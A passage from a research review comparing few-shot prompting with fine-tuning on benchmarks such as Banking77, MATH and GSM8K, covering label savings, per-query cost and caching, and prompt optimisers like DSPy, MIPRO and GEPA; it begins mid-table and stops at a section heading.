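| Wang and colleagues | Reasoning models, up to 32B | 1 to 3, similar to the query | No demonstrations | Down 1 to 35 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 3 of its own | No demonstrations | Down 3.4 points |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 3 of its own | No demonstrations | Down 19.4 points |
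| | Gemma 4 E4B | 3 of its own | No demonstrations | Up 10.2 points |
| Chung and colleagues | Reasoning models, up to 685B | 16 to 128 | 16 solutions | Up on most tasks |

The fourth column matters most. Chung and colleagues' detailed scores begin at 16 solutions, so they show that 128 are often better than 16, but not whether either is better than none. Accuracy could fall with the first few solutions and partly recover as more are added, in which case Wang and colleagues and Chung and colleagues would both be right. Qwen3-8B scored 83.2 per cent without demonstrations on a mixed sample of MATH in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and 57.6 per cent with 16 solutions on geometry in Chung and colleagues' tests. Geometry may be harder than the rest of MATH, but a gap that large makes the missing zero-shot score important.

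The scoring may also matter. Chung and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the extracted answer exactly matches the reference, after some standardising. Cheng and colleagues showed how much demonstrations can raise scores under such a rule just by fixing the answer format. A format effect would also explain why Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain when the solutions were copied from the wrong problem, since it could still imitate the format of the final answers. Chung and colleagues did not separate format from reasoning in this way, so format is only a possible explanation.

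The two studies of reasoning models have consistent findings on the choice of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues retrieved the most similar problems, and Chung and colleagues found that those were the worst ones to use. Some of the harm in the first study may therefore come from its selection method, though Wang and colleagues did not try dissimilar problems.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show a limit to Chung and colleagues' advice about self-written solutions, because a model's own solutions may be the best demonstrations available and still be worse than none. Ministral scored 19 points lower with its own correct solutions than with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. Gemma 4, which gained ten points, had the lowest zero-shot score of the three models. The weakest models also gained most in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

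*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex, 2026) reports that longer reasoning in the demonstrations generally raised the scores of base models (models without later training to follow instructions) on 500 MATH problems. On harder competition problems, the developers dropped the demonstrations, because these can limit how long a model reasons, and drew up to 32 attempts at each problem instead.

Settling this would require running one reasoning model on the same problems with 0, 1, 3, 16 and 128 worked solutions, and scoring the answers in a way that does not depend on their format. Until then, the evidence favours different defaults for different tasks. For sorting messages into 77 intents, more demonstrations usually help, up to thousands, but far fewer work as well if they are similar to the message being sorted. For problems that a reasoning model can already work through, the baseline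 is its score with no demonstrations and an instruction specifying the answer format.

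## How much annotated data a prompt replaces

Researchers can measure how much annotated data a prompt replaces by fine-tuning a model on more and more annotated data until it is as accurate as the prompted model, then counting the labels used.

Published results on Banking77 suggest that about 220 demonstrations can replace 770 training labels, a saving of roughly 550. Casanueva and colleagues' BERT, fine-tuned on 770 labelled messages, classified 83.4 per cent of the test messages correctly. Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*, gave Mistral 7B a prompt with 6,000 tokens of demonstrations, about 220 messages, and it scored 83.5 per cent.

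The two experiments used different test messages. The amount of annotated data a prompt replaces also depends heavily on the model. With about 120 demonstrations, Gemma 2 2B scored 41.7 per cent, half of BERT's score. If the prompted model is strong enough, there may be no equivalent amount of annotated data, because the fine-tuned model never catches up, even with the full training set.

### Reading the rate off learning curves

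*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) introduced this kind of measurement. Its "prompt" was a text pattern, without demonstrations, that turned each training item into a fill-in-the-blank sentence. For questions about a passage, the pattern put "Based on the previous passage" before the question and a blank after it, and the model learned to fill the blank with "Yes" or "No". The comparison model used a new output layer instead of a pattern, which turned the model's vectors into a score for each class.

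Both versions started from RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights. Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned them on growing samples, from 10 items up to each full dataset, in 1,892 runs. At any accuracy A that both versions reached, the difference in training items is the number of labels the pattern saved. The prompt's value is the average saving over the range of accuracies that the two curves share:

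advantage = [1 / (A_high − A_low)] ∫ [n_plain(A) − n_pattern(A)] dA.

Suppose the plain model needs 400 items to reach 70 per cent and 1,000 to reach 80, while the model with the pattern needs 100 and 500. The pattern then saves 300 items at 70 per cent and 500 at 80. If the saving grows steadily in between, the average is 400.

On MNLI, the pattern was worth about 3,500 annotated examples. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 280 on RTE, a small dataset of inference between sentences. On WiC, the word-meaning task that GPT-3 had failed, it was worth −424, meaning the model learned faster without it. Some of the estimates are imprecise, such as the one for COPA, a test of cause and effect, which was 288 with a standard deviation of 242.

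Le Scao and Rush also replaced "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, the pattern still saved about 3,350 items, so the meaning of the answer words contributed little. On CB, which has 250 items, the meaningful words accounted for 78 of the 90 items saved.

When a model is prompted with demonstrations, its weights stay fixed, so its accuracy with a given prompt doesn't depend on how many labels are available. The prompt replaces as many labels as a fine-tuned model needs to match that accuracy, and this number depends on the fine-tuning method. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) trained models on 16 labels per class and averaged their accuracy over eleven datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.7 per cent, and LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them, reached 86.2. Both varied a lot from one random seed to another. Fine-tuning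 with a text pattern reached 90.5 per cent. A team that compares its prompt with ordinary fine-tuning will therefore credit the prompt with more labels than a team that uses patterns.

Leaving out development data can distort the count in the other direction, making fine-tuning seem to need fewer labels than it does. In another experiment in the same paper, the models had 64 or 128 training examples, but most datasets provided another 1,024 for choosing settings. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which uses Le Scao and Rush's idea to study when a trained model overtakes a ready-made one, warns that a large development set makes results from small training sets look too good.

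### Early comparisons

Fine-tuning did better than demonstrations in the first careful comparisons of the two. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, started from T0, an 11-billion-weight model already trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. Their method, T-Few, keeps T0's weights fixed and learns short vectors that scale some of its internal signals up or down. The vectors for one task take up only 4.2 megabytes.

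With 20 to 70 labelled examples per task, T-Few scored 72.4 per cent across nine datasets, and GPT-3 scored 66.6 with the same number of demonstrations. On RAFT, a set of eleven practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, T-Few scored 75.8 per cent, GPT-3 62.7 and a human baseline 73.5. By these figures, giving GPT-3 demonstrations saved no labels. But T0, the model that T-Few fine-tunes, scored 66.9 per cent on the nine datasets with no examples, slightly above GPT-3 with demonstrations. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of T0's earlier training.

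In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using the same models and the same 16 examples. They tested seven versions of OPT, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and used ten random draws of examples for each test. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary test items. Mosbach and colleagues also tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to detect models that judge by shared words.

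| Fine-tuning's lead on HANS (points) | 6.7 billion weights | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 RTE examples | 12 | 11 | −2 |
| After 16 MNLI examples | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The lead was gone at the largest model size, the only one where prompting worked well on HANS. Fine-tuning could also keep improving with more examples, while OPT's context window was too small for even 32 demonstrations from RTE, a limit that has since mostly disappeared.

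### From 16 labels to 5,000

More recent estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Three demonstrations matched fine-tuning on 5,000 problems with solutions. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. In a separate test with up to 1,300 demonstrations, accuracy fell sharply after about 900.

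The figure of 5,000 probably overstates the human work saved. A language model wrote the problems and solutions in Hu and colleagues' dataset, so nobody had to annotate them. The models could already do mathematics without examples, and Cheng and colleagues' masking tests showed that worked solutions can raise scores just by setting the format of the answer. Three examples are enough to set the format. The rate may therefore be high more because fine-tuning on the first few thousand items added little than because the demonstrations taught much.

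*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning on tasks that have human scores. In one task, rating how much fear of immigration a text expresses, the best prompt gave Qwen 2.5 72B five demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs of texts, nearly matched that prompt's correlation with the human scores and equalled its average error. In a second task, rating grandstanding, a much smaller model, DeBERTa, beat the best prompt on correlation after training on 500 pairs, but it needed more pairs to match the prompt's average error.

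| | Task | Demonstrations | Labels for a fine-tuned model to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | Inference between sentences | 16 | 16 or fewer |
| *Measuring Scalar Constructs* | Fear of immigration | 5 | About 500 pairs |
| Khatri and colleagues, with BERT's earlier scores | Banking77 | About 220 | About 770 |
| Hu and colleagues | Mathematics | 3 | About 5,000 |

The social science and Banking77 rows compare different models. In the social science row, the prompted model was nine times the size of the fine-tuned one, so some of the 500 pairs made up for the fine-tuned model's smaller size.

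On simple classification, prompting can lose most of its advantage over fine-tuning after only a few labels. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 3B on classifying questions and news stories. With two or three labels per class, prompting beat two fine-tuning methods by a wide margin, but nearly all of its advantage was at three labels per class or fewer, which is at most twelve labels for the four news topics. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), fine-tuning the company's models usually starts to help at 50 to 100 examples.

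A prompt can also match a fine-tuned model without reducing the number of labels needed. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B with 10 to 20 demonstrations beat a fine-tuned version of BERT by 1 per cent at sorting software requirements by type. The demonstrations came from searching the labelled dataset for examples worded like the query, so the method needed labels for the whole dataset, not just for the 10 to 20 examples in each prompt.

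### Extraction, medicine and law

Fine-tuning most clearly beats prompting on tasks that require marking and classifying parts of a text. In *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on four such tasks, and prompting never beat fine-tuning. The table shows Gemma 7B's F1 scores, the measure that macro-F1 averages over classes.

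| | Classes | Training sentences | Ten demonstrations | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities in news | 4 | 14,041 | 67.7 | 93.2 |
| Aspects of arguments about the minimum wage | 12 | 670 | 10.2 | 35.9 |
| Details in banking and hotel requests | 17 | 2,152 | 30.8 | 76.6 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 27 | 21,244 | 23.7 | 84.0 |

These results do not show how many annotated sentences a prompt can replace, because they compare ten labels with hundreds or thousands and nothing in between. Gemma fine-tuned on 100 sentences might or might not also have beaten the prompt. Ten random sentences also cannot illustrate 27 classes well, and the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smallest where there were the fewest classes.

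Results in medicine follow the same order. *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition* tested GPT-4o-mini on finding the names of rare diseases in text. F1 was 70.2 with no demonstrations, 77.6 with the best few-shot prompt and 83.7 after fine-tuning. BioClinicalBERT, an older model pretrained on biomedical text, scored 70.4, so GPT-4o-mini needed only a few demonstrations to beat it. For diseases in general, fine-tuning beat the best prompt by a much wider margin, 70.2 to 51.8.

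In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, which used Spanish health records, the best few-shot prompt reached a macro-F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the best fine-tuned models. Demonstrations helped most with concepts such as "low energy" and "poor insight", where they raised F1 by about 0.4 on average. In *PVminerLLM* (2026), which used messages written by patients, one or two demonstrations helped a little, but even the largest model still missed many of the finer categories until it was fine-tuned.

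*LAMUS* (2026) tested models on classifying sentences from American court opinions by their role in the argument. Llama 3 8B scored 65 to 67 per cent without demonstrations, depending on the prompt's formatting. Adding between 5 and 100 fixed demonstrations lowered its score, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 85.3 per cent. Demonstrations made little difference to the score of SaulLM-54B, a larger model.

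The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and prompting a stronger model usually gives a higher score. On Banking77, Kimi-K2-Instruct without training on the task outscored BERT trained on the full training set, though on an easier test. Stronger models may also improve prompting scores on extraction with 27 classes, but these studies cannot show by how much.

### Learning facts from the prompt or from training

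Prompting and fine-tuning can also differ in how well the model generalizes beyond familiar kinds of item. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required an inference from them. The documents described invented people and things, so the model could not have learned the answers beforehand.

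One dataset had 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in the documents, and the model was tested on giving the name from the description. With the documents in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always chose names that had appeared in the answer position during training. Another test used syllogisms with nonsense words. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, and prompting did much better still.

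In-context learning's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on 2,200 articles about an invented system of categories. The facts in these articles supported one another, and fine-tuning alone gave the model some ability to reverse them. Neither method did well when the documents stated only one fact about a category. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt for their largest datasets, because longer prompts caused interference.

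In one study, researchers prompted a model with the training documents, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as prompting, and in many cases better. This takes more computation before training but no extra computation for each query.

These results are compatible with Mosbach and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning generalises at least as well as prompting in most sizes of OPT. Their models had to label sentence pairs in both training and testing, while Lampinen and colleagues' models had to use a fact in a direction they had not practised. For a bank, the difference would matter more for the written guidelines than for the labelled messages. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "top_up_reverted covers payments that arrive and then disappear" might not produce that intent when given its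 description, though it could easily do so with the sentence in its prompt.

### Tables, graphs and other structured data

The studies discussed so far used text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised models for nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and proteins. Language models were competitive when labelled examples were extremely scarce. On tables, for instance, the TabLLM method came closer to the performance of gradient-boosted trees, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees. Rezaee found no evidence that language models can replace specialised models in general.

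Even the good results with few examples may be inflated. Rezaee cites work by Bordt and colleagues, who could not rule out that some strong results on tabular data came from memorisation of the benchmark. If a model has already seen a dataset in training, a few demonstrations will appear to replace thousands of labels that the model had already seen. Results also depend on how the researcher writes the data as text. When Fatemi and colleagues changed only the wording that described a graph, accuracy moved by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task.

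Rezaee selected the papers alone, and agreement with an independent rater was only moderate (kappa = 0.53). But according to the checks, the search missed few relevant papers.

### When the saving runs out

A prompt saves labels once but costs more on every query, since the model has to process the demonstrations as well as the new input. Suppose that a fine-tuned model needs n labels to match a prompt with k demonstrations. Each label costs a, training costs T, each demonstration has t tokens, and the model's provider charges p per token. Fine-tuning costs na + T before the first query. Prompting costs ka at the start and then an extra ktp per query. The totals are equal after

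((n − k)a + T) / (ktp)

queries, and the prompt is cheaper up to that point.

In an illustrative case, training a model costs T = $100 and needs n = 5,000 labels at a = $0.20 each, while the prompt uses k = 77 demonstrations (one per intent) of t = 40 tokens each, at p = $1 per million tokens. The prompt saves $985 in labels and $100 in training, or $1,085 in total, but its demonstrations add 3,080 tokens, or about a third of a cent, to each query. The added cost equals the savings after about 352,000 queries, which a bank with 10,000 messages a day would reach in five weeks. At 27 tokens per demonstration, the average for Banking77, the two are equal after about 522,000 queries.

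Caching lets a prompt serve many more queries before its demonstrations cost more than annotating training data. Because attention draws only on earlier text, the model can store the keys and values of fixed demonstrations at the start of the prompt and reuse them for every query. Providers that offer caching charge less for the stored tokens. If they charge a tenth of the normal price, the prompt can serve ten times as many queries before reaching that point.

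| Queries until the costs are equal | No caching | Cached tokens at a quarter of the price | Cached tokens at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5,000, $1 per million tokens | 352,000 | 1.4 million | 3.5 million |
| n = 5,000, $5 per million tokens | 70,000 | 282,000 | 704,000 |
| n = 500, $1 per million tokens | 60,000 | 240,000 | 599,000 |
| n = 500, $5 per million tokens | 12,000 | 48,000 | 120,000 |

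The number of annotated examples a prompt replaces matters as much as the price. At 10,000 messages a day, the bank would take almost a year to reach 3.5 million queries, but a little over a day to reach 12,000.

Retrieving demonstrations for each query weakens the case for prompting, because the cache is of little use when the demonstrations keep changing, and the bank has to label the whole pool. If the bank labels 5,000 messages and shows the model the 77 most similar to each query, it saves only the $100 training cost compared with fine-tuning, and fine-tuning becomes cheaper after about 32,000 queries.

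The formula assumes that reading the query itself costs the same with both models, but it may cost far less with a small fine-tuned model. Liu, Tam and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 with 41 demonstrations needed over 1,000 times as much computation per query as T-Few. They calculated that caching would cut GPT-3's figure by a factor of about 41, to around 30 times T-Few's. Training T-Few took half an hour on one processor, cost about $2, and used as much computation as 20 prompted queries to GPT-3 without caching. Caching also takes memory, which for GPT-3 would be more than 144 gigabytes to store the keys and values of 32 long demonstrations.

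The calculation may not matter for a small job. Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cheap Learning* that many social science questions need only a few thousand classified texts. Labelling enough of them to train a model can amount to doing the whole job by hand. Their budget includes recruiting coders, training them and checking their agreement, so $0.20 per label may be too low. They add that researchers need a good test set with either method.

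### Smaller prompts

A team with too few labels to fine-tune well can use them to shorten the prompt. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) tests a method that trains a small, conventional classifier to rule out unlikely classes. The prompt then includes demonstrations only for the remaining classes, and the language model chooses among those classes. On four datasets, the method did better than ordinary few-shot prompts when there were enough labels to train the classifier, and about as well when there were not. A bank that could cut 77 intents to five for each message would need about a fifteenth as many demonstrations in each prompt.

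Khatri and colleagues shorten the prompt by compressing the demonstrations. Their system, MemCom, uses two copies of the language model. One reads all the demonstrations, and the other starts with a fixed number of "memory tokens" that gather information from the first copy's vectors in every layer. The original model, whose weights do not change, then answers queries by attending to the memory tokens instead of the demonstrations.

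Khatri and colleagues compared this with the simplest alternative, using fewer demonstrations. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B with 768 tokens instead of 6,000.

| Accuracy (%) | All demonstrations | Fewer demonstrations | MemCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77 labels) | 83.5 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
| Clinc150 (151 labels) | 87.1 | 69.8 | 82.4 |
| HWU64 (64 labels) | 88.4 | 72.5 | 83.9 |
| TREC, detailed question types (47 labels) | 82.7 | 68.6 | 79.8 |
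| TREC, broad question types (6 labels) | 86.6 | 82.9 | 83.3 |

Compression helped most when there were many labels. Only about 28 Banking77 messages fit in 768 tokens, so most intents had no demonstration without compression. With six labels, MemCom was hardly better than leaving some demonstrations out. Compression could also reduce accuracy. When Khatri and colleagues compressed HWU64 demonstrations to a third of their length for Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 53.8 per cent, against 65.0 with fewer demonstrations.

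MemCom learns from ordinary text, so training it requires no task labels, but it takes 80 to 160 billion tokens for each language model. That is practical for a model developer but not for a bank. Khatri and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on translation from rarer languages, where the model has to look up exact words in the demonstrations.

### Fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt

The two methods can also be combined. In-context fine-tuning puts several demonstrations before each training input and raises the probability of the correct answer given both. After training, prompts to the model also include demonstrations.

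Dukić and colleagues tried this on their four extraction tasks with one, five or ten demonstrations, and it added little to ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma 7B's best scores were 93.8 on named entities (up 0.6 points), 37.2 on argument aspects (up 1.3), 84.4 on semantic roles (up 0.4) and 76.0 on banking and hotel requests (down 0.6). Each score is the best of six settings on the test data, so gains this small could be chance. Mistral 7B improved more on argument aspects, the task with the least training data, from 32.7 to 37.7. On semantic roles, ten demonstrations lowered its score by 9 to 14 points.

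A better reason to combine the methods is that a fine-tuned model can lose the ability to use new examples. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights to translate from English into four languages. When the prompt contained an example very similar to the query, models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. This would be a problem for a team that wants to correct mistakes by adding examples to the prompt instead of retraining.

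In-context fine-tuning did not automatically solve it. Malu and colleagues found that the result depended on which demonstrations the model saw in training:

- **Random demonstrations.** The model learned to ignore them. Its accuracy hardly rose when the prompt contained a close match, and it then did worse than an ordinarily fine-tuned model.
- **The most similar demonstrations.** The model made good use of close matches but translated less well when there were none, and it was more inclined to copy from the prompt.
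- **A mixture.** Some training items had random demonstrations, some had similar ones, and some had one similar demonstration among random ones. This model was among the best at every level of similarity.

To measure copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt and shuffled the answers so that every demonstration had the wrong one. A model that matches inputs should give the answer now paired with the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly may give any of the other answers. The model trained on similar demonstrations gave those other answers more often.

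The mixture also worked well for turning questions into database commands and for interpreting requests in Spanish, German and French. For database commands, training on the most similar demonstrations didn't hurt performance on unfamiliar questions, because the labelled pool was so small that the most similar examples were often not very similar, so the model got a mixture anyway.

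## The annotated data that is still needed

A prompt with eight demonstrations can depend on hundreds of labels, because the candidate pool, the development set and the test set all need them. Counts of the labels saved by prompting often omit all of these.

*DSPy* (2023) introduced a tool for building prompts automatically and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It used 200 problems with answers for training, 300 for development and the official test set of 1,319. The simplest prompts had eight demonstrations, drawn at random from the 200. A team that used the same split to search for the best eight would need 500 labelled problems to build the prompt and 1,819 including the test set, which is more than 200 for each demonstration in the prompt.

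The test set is often the largest of the three because small differences in accuracy are hard to measure. For a prompt that is 90 per cent accurate, a standard error of one point takes 900 items. A development set can be smaller because it only has to rank the candidates, and about 250 items were enough to pick a good ordering. The winning prompt's score on that set is too high, however, because it is partly luck, as with orderings. Suppose 32 prompts are all 80 per cent accurate and a team scores each on 100 development items. If their errors are unrelated, the luckiest prompt will score about 88 per cent. Real prompts tend to fail on the same items, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

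### Choosing a prompt with five labels

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that researchers had greatly overestimated what models could do with a few examples. The models saw only a few, but the researchers had used a large labelled set to choose the prompt wording and other settings, a practice they call tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, those choices must rely on the same few labels. Anyone with hundreds of labels for choosing a prompt could train on them instead, so Perez and colleagues think a tuned prompt should be compared with a model trained on all of the labels, including the development set. In an extreme case, CLIP, an image model known for its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet photographs, had its prompts and label names tuned on ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

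Perez and colleagues tested how well five labeled examples could serve both as demonstrations and as the data for choosing a prompt's wording. They used LAMA, a test of factual recall, with nine models of 82 million to 175 billion weights. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had about 12 wordings, such as "The birthplace of Dante was". They tried two ways to choose among them. Cross-validation hides each of the five examples in turn, puts the other four in the prompt and measures the probability the model gives the hidden answer. Minimum description length measures how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. They averaged both measures over all 120 orders of the five examples.

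The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best wording 21 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for a random guess. With most of the models, its choice beat an average wording only about 56 per cent of the time. Using up to 40 labels instead of five did not consistently improve the results, and neither did more computation.

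Part of the 5 to 7 points may be luck. Perez and colleagues estimated each wording's accuracy on 120 held-out facts, and if they used that same estimate to pick the best wording, its score is too high, as the winning score on a development set is. The models they tested also could not follow instructions well, so the choice of wording may matter less for current models.

The same problem affects fine-tuning. ADAPET, which led the few-shot rankings on SuperGLUE at the time, fine-tunes a model on 32 labelled examples, but its developers had used further labelled examples to decide when to stop training and how many words to mask. It averaged 77.2 with the best settings but 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples alone, slightly below the average for all the settings tried (73.9).

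Saglam and Kalogerias have since tried to improve prompts using only the demonstrations already in them. Their method adjusts the vectors of the prompt's tokens so that the model predicts the demonstrated answers more confidently. On the format-recognition task, it raised accuracy from 17 to 36 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 7 to 17 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but did not help Gemma 2 2B. It made no difference on two copying tasks. The method also needs access to the model's input vectors, which ordinary commercial interfaces do not provide.

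### How a prompt optimiser works

DSPy, one of the best-known prompt optimisers, takes three things from the user:

- **A program.** This is one or more calls to a language model. The user describes each call by its inputs and outputs, such as "question -> answer", and DSPy writes the prompt.
- **A metric.** This is a function that scores the program's output, for example by checking whether it matches the right answer.
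- **Training items.** Usually these need only an input and a final answer. Nobody has to label the steps in between.

DSPy then makes its own demonstrations by bootstrapping, which, like reinforced in-context learning, keeps only the model's successful attempts:

1. It runs the program on the training items, sometimes with extra randomness or with a stronger "teacher" program, and records the input and output of every step.
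2. It saves the records whose final answers pass the metric as possible demonstrations.
3. It draws random sets of demonstrations from the records it kept, scores the program with each set on the development items, and returns the best one.

On GSM8K, the second step replaced reasoning that people had written. A program that had GPT-3.5 reason before answering solved 50.0 per cent of the development problems with no demonstrations and 63.0 per cent with eight random questions and answers. Demonstrations with human-written reasoning raised this to 78.6 per cent, and bootstrapped demonstrations raised it to 80.3. On the test set, the program scored 72.4 per cent with human-written reasoning and 72.9 with bootstrapped demonstrations. Most of the drop probably comes from harder test problems, because the score with human-written reasoning fell almost as far, and those prompts involved no search.

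The filter checks only the final answers, so it can pass faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. On a task with two labels, about half of all blind guesses would pass. The filter therefore works best on tasks where a lucky answer is unlikely, such as arithmetic.

Early versions of DSPy tuned only the demonstrations. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimiser that also tunes the instructions. As before, it bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each step of the program. It then gives a language model a summary of the data, a summary of the program, some bootstrapped demonstrations, and earlier prompts with their scores, and has the model write several candidate instructions for each step. Finally, it searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations.

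Trying every combination is rarely possible. According to *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), the "heavy" setting of MIPROv2, the current version, proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. That makes 324 combinations for a program with one step, and about 105,000 for a program with two steps and as many candidates for each. MIPRO uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far to pick promising combinations. It scores each one on a small random batch of training items and updates the statistical model. At regular intervals, it runs the combination with the best average on the full training set, and it returns the best of these fully scored combinations.

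Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 500 training items, 500 development items and up to 2,000 test items for each task. Other studies have used fewer. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) allowed 200 training and 300 validation items for a light version of MIPRO and described this as economical. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), a study of annotation, used DSPy to select demonstrations from 100 labelled items.

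### Whether examples or rules do more

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared optimised instructions, optimised demonstrations and both together on seven tasks, using Llama 3 8B.

| Test score (%) | Starting prompt | Best instructions | Best demonstrations | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with nested negation | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| Questions that need two articles | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
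| The same, with rules for the answer's format | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| Iris species from measurements | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| The same, with a typing error in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease, yes or no | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations did better than instructions on every task except the third, where the required format of the answer depended on whether it was a person, a date, a place or something else. A few examples cannot cover a rule with many conditions, but a sentence can state each one. In the iris task, by contrast, a few measured flowers show roughly where one species ends and the next begins, which the optimiser's instructions failed to describe. The heart disease result probably has less to do with medicine, because a yes-or-no classifier that is right 26.8 per cent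 of the time is far worse than a coin toss. The demonstrations may mainly have corrected reversed or badly formatted answers.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, reached a similar conclusion with more optimisers. They tested PaLM 2 on difficult reasoning tasks, using a fifth of each task's items for validation and the rest for testing. Each search could score up to 32 candidate prompts. Each prompt had three demonstrations, which were validation items that the model had answered correctly.

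| Average accuracy of PaLM 2 (%) | No demonstrations | Random demonstrations | Optimised demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| Best optimised instruction | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.3 |

Three well-chosen demonstrations with a standard instruction beat random demonstrations with the best optimised instruction. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 83.3 per cent with three optimised demonstrations and 80.4 per cent with every correctly answered validation item in the prompt.

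Some of the optimised instructions also contained examples. When an optimiser shows a model its past mistakes and has it rewrite the instruction, the model sometimes copies those mistakes into the new text. Wan and colleagues separately tested the parts of one such instruction, for a task about adjective order. The full text scored 84.5 per cent, the copied examples alone 80.5, and the rest of the text 71.0.

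They also object to the term "zero-shot" for methods that optimise only the instruction, because these methods need labelled validation items to score candidate instructions. The items that the model gets right can also serve as demonstrations, so leaving them out of the prompt saves no annotation.

### Instructions that improve by trial and error

A year later, the balance shifted towards instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, described an optimiser that changes only the instructions and uses written feedback as well as scores:

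1. GEPA splits the labelled items into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. It picks one of the prompts it has so far and runs it on a few items from the feedback set.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any comments on what went wrong, and rewrites the instruction.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same few items, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the collection.
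5. GEPA repeats from step 2 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

In step 2, GEPA picks at random from the prompts that have the top score on at least one item, leaving out any prompt that another matches or beats on every item. The more items a prompt leads on, the more likely GEPA is to pick it, so a prompt that leads on six items is picked twice as often as one that leads on three. This keeps a prompt that handles a few unusual cases well in use even if its average is lower. In a test on four tasks, always picking the prompt with the best average instead cut the gain from 12.4 points to 6.1.

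GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0 over six tasks with simple starting prompts, 58.7 with instructions and demonstrations from MIPROv2, and 65.2 with GEPA's instructions alone. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change since 2024 partly to models getting better at following instructions and working out why an answer failed.

The instructions do include examples, though, and a rule with a worked example is close to a demonstration. Under one instruction, when a first search has found only part of the answer, the model should look for the wider subject that links the documents and use it to write a second query. The example is a question about a region's population where the first search found only a small parish, and the suggested second query is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

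GEPA reduces the number of program runs needed for training more clearly than it reduces the need for labelled data. With Qwen3 8B, it used 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task, compared with 24,000 for a reinforcement learning method, but most of GEPA's runs scored prompts on the labelled selection set.

### The comparisons of 2026

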